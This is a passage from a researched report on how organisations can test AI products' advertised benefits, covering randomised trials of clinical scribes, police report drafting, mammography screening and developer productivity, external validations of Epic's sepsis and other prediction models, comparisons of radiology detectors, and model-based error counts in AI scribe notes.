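Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a rival scribe called Nabla, and the third worked as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The assignment procedure kept the groups similar in their previous note-writing time, burnout and number of clinic days.

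Nabla users cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX users cut theirs by an estimated 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. The difference between the two products is about eight percentage points, but the margin of error is about as large, so a hospital has only weak grounds for choosing Nabla over DAX on speed.

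Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten. If all of Nabla's 9.5% saving in note-writing time came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, the scribe cut note-writing time by roughly a third when doctors used it. A hospital that pays for a license per doctor would still get only the 9.5% saving unless it persuaded doctors to use the scribe more often.

Both groups with scribes also scored almost three points better than the control group on a 10-to-50 survey scale of burnout and working conditions. Random assignment doesn't make these answers more reliable, because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and those who were pleased to have one may have answered more positively. DAX users reported this improvement although the trial found no clear time saving for them. The improvement may be real, since a scribe could make a visit less tiring without shortening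 it, but Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm it. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the trial covered a single academic medical center for a short period.

A second trial, at the Wisconsin hospital system UW Health, had similar results for well-being. Consultant360 reports that clinicians with an AI scribe were less exhausted but did not find their work significantly more fulfilling. The quality of the notes remained high, and the software's performance did not drift during the trial. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, the trial ran from August 2024 to March 2025. UW Health then expanded the scribe to about 800 clinicians and has kept monitoring it on a dashboard.

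Larger comparisons exist, but they don't use random assignment. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, describes a comparison of more than 1,800 AI scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. It found modest reductions in documentation time. The large sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for differences between clinicians who use a scribe and those who don't.

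### Police reports

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses an OpenAI model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. Axon's press release for the April 2024 launch quoted an officer who said that users spent 82% less time writing reports. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, agreed to a randomised trial before fully adopting the product. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) assigned 42 willing patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as before.

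They first calculated how many reports they would need. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (s/d)² observations, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Manchester's reports had taken 55 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 47 minutes, and the researchers wanted to detect a saving of 10 minutes. The rule gives about 350 reports per group, close to the 351 they calculated. Detecting a saving of five minutes would take four times as many reports.

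The trial produced 755 reports. The department's records system had stored the times when officers opened and submitted each report, so nobody had to estimate them. Adams and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups.

In the trial's main analysis, officers with Draft One took 30 minutes less than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. The control group averaged 111 minutes in that analysis, so even an 82% saving would fall inside the interval. The estimate is imprecise because a few reports had extremely long times. The researchers also ran an analysis on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such reports. Its interval runs from about 20% less time to 20% more. That rules out a saving close to 82%, but not a saving of 10%, which some police chiefs might think worth paying for.

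*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey after the trial in which 48% of the officers who had used the product said it saved them time. Their opinions of its speed and usefulness did not differ significantly from those of officers in the control group, who had not used it in the trial. Many officers may have expected such a tool to save time. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*) that Draft One takes less thinking, and that this "feels like time savings". He believes officers lost time checking the drafts and still had to do data entry that the software can't handle.

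Axon told Proof News that its figures come from many agencies and that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, or 40% of Manchester's earlier average, which is twice the largest saving consistent with the logarithmic analysis. Other departments may write longer narratives or use fewer templates, so Manchester's result may not hold everywhere. But Anchorage's police also dropped Draft One after a three-month pilot. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes their deputy chief as saying the department did not find the significant time savings it had hoped for.

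A product that saves no time could still improve the reports. To test this, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 experienced police supervisors without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors could not tell the two kinds apart and approved about 22% of each. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy but saw no overall difference in quality. With six ratings, chance could produce one such result up to a quarter of the time, so the accuracy finding needs repeating. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, notes that only 20 of the 80 reports were AI-assisted.

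In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for police and forensic staff, Adams warns chiefs that officers may love a tool and say it saves time even when the records show no saving. A department with a records system like Manchester's can check for itself whether a tool saves time.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one radiologist read most of the others. The software also helped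 the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. Counting only the cancers found at screening could be misleading, because some of them might never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading. They had decided in advance that this meant ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support met this standard.

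In a randomised trial in breast cancer screening, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This is far stronger evidence than a vendor's AUC, because the trial measured what happened to women when radiologists used the software.

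A hospital can rely on these results only if it plans to use the software in a similar way. A clinic with one reader per mammogram has no second readings to cut, so Sweden's 44% reduction doesn't apply to it. The review also describes a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and another in Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. In the Korean study, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates an average over all three studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

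### Software developers and a result that went out of date

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one, with equal odds. Because they randomized tasks rather than developers, they could compare each developer's work with and without AI.

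Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The developers reported their own working times, but reporting how long a finished task took is easier than estimating how much time AI saved.

The 19% slowdown applies to experts using tools from the first half of 2025 on large projects they knew very well. METR's later work shows that this figure is no longer a good guide to the effect of coding tools.

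| METR's experiments | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025, 16 developers | AI allowed or not | 19% longer with AI (range: 2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | AI allowed or not | 18% shorter with AI (range: 38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | AI allowed or not | 4% shorter with AI (range: 15% shorter to 9% longer) |
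| Published November 2026 | Newer or older AI model | Newer model about 1.8 times as fast |

METR considers the two middle results unreliable and probably too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI probably helped most. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

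Other buyers could run into the same difficulty, because employees will accept a lottery for a tool they have never had more readily than they will give up one they use every day. The best time for a lottery is therefore before the general rollout.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them up to eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This was a small test of the method on a single task, and it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But a buyer could use the same design to decide whether a more expensive version of a product is worth the price.

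### Products that change before the results arrive

A common objection to trials is that they take too long. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then a new version of the software had been on the market for more than a year.

A buyer that runs its own trial avoids much of the delay in published research. Lukac and colleagues tested the two scribes for only two months, but the results appeared almost 11 months after the trial ended. A hospital could have read its own figures within weeks. The mammography results took so long mainly because the researchers had to wait up to two years for missed cancers to appear, and most office products have no outcome that takes that long to measure.

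One drawback of short trials is that staff may still be learning to use the product. To address this, a buyer can measure again after six months, provided the control group still doesn't have the product.

When a vendor releases a new version, a buyer can also test it on stored cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the version of Transpara from the Swedish trial with its successor on 117,709 past examinations from Norway with known outcomes. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The new version also gave that score to slightly more examinations overall, which under Sweden's rules would mean about five extra second readings per 1,000 women.

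With the new version, eleven of the cancers found at screening dropped from the highest score to a lower one. A version that is better on average can still miss cases that the old one caught. A test on stored images doesn't measure how radiologists will respond to the new scores, but a hospital can use it to judge whether the original trial is still a reasonable guide.

### Staggered rollout

An organization that doesn't want to withhold a useful product from anyone for long can introduce it in stages and draw lots for the order. For example, a city with 12 offices might add three offices a month. In the second month, six offices have the product and six are still waiting, so the city can compare the two groups knowing that a holiday or new regulation that changes the workload affects both. Every office has the product by the fourth month, and few organizations could train all their staff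 much faster.

In a staggered rollout, the order in which offices get the tool has to be random. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, but the firms chose when to adopt them. A firm might buy the tools just as it takes on more work, and statistical methods can only partly correct for that. A staggered rollout also loses its control group once the last office joins, so it can't measure effects that take a year to appear.

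Chen and Stratton found that AI tools made developers more productive at coding, but with AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. The firms' output therefore rose by less than the gain in coding. A city that measures only how quickly staff draft letters could miss a similar bottleneck among the managers who sign them. It would do better to count how many cases the whole office finishes.

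People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can overstate how much more valuable it makes their work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Extra tasks like those in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries may explain part of the gap.

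### Shared tools and rare harms

Staff in the control group may borrow a colleague's login or use a free chatbot at home, which makes the product look less effective than it is. If 80% of the licensed group and 20% of the control group use it, the measured difference will be about 60% of the true effect, so a real saving of 20 minutes will look like 12. The trial would also need almost three times as many people to detect the saving. Usage logs can show how much sharing took place on the buyer's own accounts, and Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check that their developers followed the rules.

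Another solution is to assign whole teams at random, so that people who sit together all have the product or all lack it. This takes more people, because members of a team tend to have similar results. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is team size and ρ measures how similar teammates' results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of people on different teams) to 1 (identical). With teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many people. An organization with only four teams can't get a reliable answer this way.

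Trials can miss rare harms, which is a more serious problem. In the scribe trial, doctors used the products in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event. If a scribe seriously harmed one patient in every 10,000 visits, a trial of that size would have about a one in five chance of recording no such case. A large hospital system could reach 15,000 visits within weeks and would eventually encounter the harm, but would recognise it only if someone traced it to the scribe's note. Even the Swedish trial of 106,000 women recorded only about 175 interval cancers.

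Before rollout, the buyer can look for such harms directly by testing the product on difficult cases, such as consultations that involve drugs with similar names. After rollout, staff need an easy way to report errors, and someone has to compare a sample of the product's output with the original recordings. A longer trial is rarely a practical way to find these harms.

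## Prediction and detection products: advertised and measured accuracy

Few AI prediction and detection products have gone through a randomised trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the public files on 691 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 1995 to 2023. Six of those files reported a randomised trial. Fewer than half gave the size of the test sample, and the median size in those that did was 300. Only 31 files described the patients' demographic characteristics.

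Buyers can rarely check a vendor's accuracy claim against files like these, so the best available evidence is usually an external validation by outside researchers.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise the condition as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

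Epic reported in its documentation that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and measured an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The researchers also counted alerts at the threshold that Michigan's own hospital had adopted, which was within the range Epic recommended.

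| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

### Why Michigan's figure was lower than Epic's

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

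Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. If doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis until the evening, Epic's data would show no sepsis until then. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, because an alert is of little use by then. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors' own suspicions.

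Singh thought Epic had measured something that mattered less to hospitals and patients, but he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

The model's accuracy also depends on the patients. When other researchers tested it at nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, entirely below Epic's range. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUC, compared with fewer than 5% at the two with the highest. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A likely reason is that patients with sepsis stand out less when many others are also very ill.

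Some hospitals did see the advertised performance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version of the sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the researchers used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that should come before real use. Epic said the researchers' threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, which would give fewer false alarms.

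This is a reasonable point about the number of alerts, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team had counted the same 183 patients, who did not get antibiotics in time, but considered the number low because it was only 7% of all sepsis cases. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts on 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients. For a disease this deadly, that could be worthwhile if a nurse can rule out sepsis in a minute or two, but it would be much harder to justify if every alert led to blood tests and antibiotics.

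Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers could see its formula and accuracy figures on their own systems. But customers could not learn from those figures how the model would perform on their own patients.

### Tests of the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. In a video meeting in February 2025, the company told researchers that its tests at three sites had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had first adjusted it to their own past data. To make the results comparable, the researchers chose a threshold for each health system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

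| Health system | AUC | Threshold that caught 60% of cases | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

This time the results supported Epic's claim. Michigan's result was just below the advertised range, and two of the others were above it. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

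MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than of Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also differed between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out of the 60% figure the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the definition before the scores were considered usable. If those patients were counted as missed, the share caught would fall to 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of them without help, since the definition includes only people who received antibiotics and had samples taken to look for an infection.

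The table also counts each patient once, while staff may see a high score for the same patient repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

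Doctors could see the new version's alerts during this test. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, making the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. That would have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by hiding the model's scores from clinicians while it scored patients in 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham.

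They then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with a CDC definition, 0.89 with the research definition used to train the model, and 0.94 with a definition adapted from a Medicare quality measure. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures for the same model and patients.

The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The model can easily rank them below seriously ill patients, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75 with the research definition, compared with 0.89 overall. Michigan's earlier AUC of 0.63 came from hospital stays, so comparing it with 0.89 exaggerates the model's improvement. The comparison by Wong and colleagues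 is fairer because both versions scored the same patients.

Small hospitals may find it hard to retrain the model. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to retrain it, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 earlier encounters. The two critical access hospitals in the study had a combined 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that average rate, one hospital would need almost three years to collect 35,000. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original version of the model.

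### Epic's other prediction tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for several of its other models with outside results. It found 22 published studies covering more than 2.3 million patients in total.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside tests | Outside studies |
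|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Sudden deterioration on a ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death in the coming months or year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The first two tools performed almost exactly as advertised. The small shortfall for readmissions may be due more to the patients than to the model. At three hospitals near Duke University, the readmission model's AUC for ordinary admissions was between 0.72 and 0.76, in line with Epic's claim. The lowest result, 0.51, came from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside the hospital, for whom Epic may not have intended the model.

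The tool that predicts death is a less clear case. In a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, its AUC was 0.82. In two studies of cancer patients it was lower, at 0.71 and 0.73, probably because ranking people by their risk of dying is harder when all of them are seriously ill. All three results were well below Epic's figure of 0.89.

The larger of the two studies on predicting missed appointments covered 92,457 patients and found an AUC of just 0.58. A clinic that used such scores to decide whom to double-book would often pick people who were going to turn up.

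Patel and colleagues warn against treating the averages as forecasts, because the same tool's results varied so much between sites. They advise hospitals to run a model silently before letting staff act on its output, as Mass General Brigham did.

### Seven lung cancer detectors on the same X-rays

Hospitals can choose from more than 300 radiology software products, but few studies compare them directly. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports on a study in which Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues ran seven commercial products on the same set of chest X-rays, one from each of 5,235 patients at one UK center. Of these patients, 72 had a confirmed lung cancer visible on the X-ray.

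| Measure | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Visible cancers found | 15 of 72 (21%) | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| Alarms that were right | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| False alarms beyond those in radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

The gap between the best and worst products is too wide to be due to chance. With 72 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers found is about 68% to 88% for the best product and 11% to 30% for the worst. Three products found more cancers than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer.

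Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that all seven products had the CE mark, which allows their sale in the European Union. A hospital that treated the mark as proof of similar quality could have bought any of them.

The best choice also depends on how the hospital uses the alarms. If it sends every patient with an alarm straight to a CT scan, 2,039 extra false alarms would give 39% of the people in this sample an unnecessary scan. If it only moves those X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue, false alarms do much less harm, and finding more cancers matters more. Maiter and colleagues warn that radiologists may hesitate to overrule the software even when it is wrong. The study tested the products without radiologists, so it didn't measure that effect.

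### Three detectors of bleeding in the brain

Researchers at a Stockholm emergency hospital made a similar comparison of three products for detecting bleeding on head CT scans, all with the CE mark and FDA clearance. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), they gave the three vendors scans from 3,902 patients. Experts reviewed every scan on which a product or one of the two radiologists had reported a possible bleed, and confirmed 176 cases.

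| Reader | Bleeds found (of 176) | False alarms (on 3,726 scans without a bleed) |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 108 (61%) | 105 |
| Product B | 112 (64%) | 94 |
| Aidoc | 159 (90%) | 39 |
| First radiologist | 152 (86%) | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 168 (95%) | 17 |

Aidoc found more bleeds than the other two products and raised fewer false alarms, so its lead didn't come from a more sensitive threshold. It also caught 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, while each of the others caught three.

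Together, Aidoc and the first radiologist would have found 96% of the bleeds if the radiologist had accepted every correct alarm and rejected every false one. The researchers expect worse results in practice. Experts did not recheck the 3,517 scans that all five readers considered clear, so the true number of bleeds may be slightly higher. The hospital plans to start using Aidoc and to study how radiologists work with it.

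A hospital can't assume Aidoc's software will find 90% of brain bleeds because it did so elsewhere. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, the software found 86% of the bleeds on 1,446 scans at a trauma center. It found 90% among inpatients and 82% among emergency patients. Among outpatients it found seven of 13, too few cases to say much about its accuracy for that group.

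How much a product adds also depends on the people already reading the scans. In Stockholm, the first readers were typically doctors training in radiology, and they found 86% of the bleeds. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* covered 2,153 scans, in which trainees found 96% of the bleeds and the AI software found 84%. The two studies used different methods to decide which scans showed a bleed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a hospital whose trainees miss only one bleed in 25 has much less to gain from such software.

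### Different thresholds and different definitions of a miss

Sometimes neither of two products is clearly better. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays at a hospital in Ankara. One found more of the fractures, lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms for these conditions. Both ran at their vendors' default thresholds, so part of the difference may come from the settings. A buyer could ask each vendor to change the threshold before comparing the products again.

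The researchers used CT scans to confirm what was in each patient's chest. The scans showed 783 lung nodules, but the researchers excluded 588 that they judged undetectable on the X-ray, mostly because of their small size. The products' detection rates for nodules therefore apply only to the remaining 195. This is a fair way to judge X-ray software, which can't find what the image doesn't show, but a doctor who reads that a product "finds 80% of nodules" might wrongly conclude that a clear result makes a nodule unlikely.

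Studies of software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans also define success differently. One product found 88% of the nodules in nearly 150 cases at a Dutch teaching hospital, in line with its vendor's specifications, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team reports success with CAD software for lung nodules*. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* tested a single vendor's tool and found that its output disagreed completely with radiologists' checked reports in 52% of cases and partly in another 32%. The two results do not show which product is better, because the second study also considered the nodules' size and type, so software could find a nodule and still disagree with the report.

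### How typical these results are

The Dutch result is one of several in which a product did about as well as in its developer's own tests. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* includes a CE-marked product for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. Its AUC fell from 0.95 in internal tests to 0.91 in external ones, but it caught 95% of the cancers in the external tests, compared with 96% in the internal ones. Epic's deterioration and intensive care tools also matched their advertised figures, as did the second version of its sepsis model at most sites.

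Published studies can't establish what share of products perform as advertised. Hospitals have little reason to write a paper about a product they tested and found nothing wrong with, while the failure of a model in hundreds of hospitals makes the news, which would make products look worse than they are. Patel and colleagues suspect a bias in the other direction, because researchers may be less likely to publish poor results or to report an AUC for them. If so, the outside figures for Epic's tools are too high.

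Tests of several products on the same images are less open to either problem if the researchers publish every result. In one test, by the European initiative Project AIR, four of seven products that look for lung nodules on X-rays did better than human readers. Two products that estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray fell short, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*.

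Even when researchers publish every result, buyers may not learn which product each one describes. In Stockholm, Aidoc agreed to be named, but the two vendors whose products missed more than a third of the bleeds asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality. A hospital considering either of those products won't find this study by searching for the product's name. It would have to ask the vendor for every outside test, including those that don't name the product.

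## Products that write text: independent error counts

Clinical notes and legal answers are harder to mark than sepsis alarms, which researchers can mark as right or wrong once they have agreed on a definition of sepsis. A note or answer may contain dozens of statements, and reviewers can disagree about whether a missing detail or an overconfident phrase is an error. The randomised trials of AI scribes mostly avoided this problem by measuring doctors' time and well-being. Researchers who counted errors got widely different results, partly because they counted in different ways.

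### Three scribes on the same 142 consultations

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. Ontario, by comparison, had tested each product on two recordings.

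An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times. In 11 of the searches it looked for one particular kind of mistake, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these after reading the full note and transcript. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings, some of which describe the same mistake. By one estimate, the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

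At least one of these findings applied to 177 of the notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21% for one product and just over 40% for the other two. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the products on these figures, because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the others received audio.

Many of the errors could have affected a patient's care. During one telephone call, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note included a physical examination that described the patient's rash. Another note gave half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had prescribed. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another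 scribe failed to pick up a patient's name and recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

None of the products had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates from the count lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no other role in the study, upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians did not know which items were which. They judged all 13 to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The clinicians turned down only one of the 46 items, so their checks don't show which explanation is right.

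Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if buyers worry about errors and about how vendors count them. The researchers did not use any Composo product to count the errors, and they published their instructions to the models, the 618 findings and the software, so anyone can repeat the method on other products. But they did not name the three scribes or publish the notes, so outsiders can't recheck the 31.3% figure.

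### The same notes under a different instruction

In the main count, the researchers told the models to refute each possible error if they reasonably could, and to reject it when uncertain. They then gave Claude Opus 5 a different instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors. They told it to judge like an informal reviewer about to sign off the note, and to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

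| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if possible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if possible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Refute if possible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, the same model upheld more than eight times as many errors, and the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

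Under the second instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld all 134 errors that the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more. Many of the additions were matters of judgment. For example, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while Claude Opus 5 upheld 88.5% of them under the second instruction. Such a mistake is easy to dismiss if the fact is somewhere in the note, but a doctor who looks only under "Allergies" could miss an allergy recorded elsewhere.

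Fox and colleagues do not consider either figure the true error rate. The strict count is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a note contains an error nobody could reasonably defend. The other count better indicates how much editing doctors may have to do.

Strict and generous methods can rank products differently. In this experiment, one scribe had the lowest share of errors upheld under both instructions, but the other two swapped places. The highest share was about 4.5 times the lowest under one instruction and 1.2 times under the other.

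### Published rates that look alike or far apart

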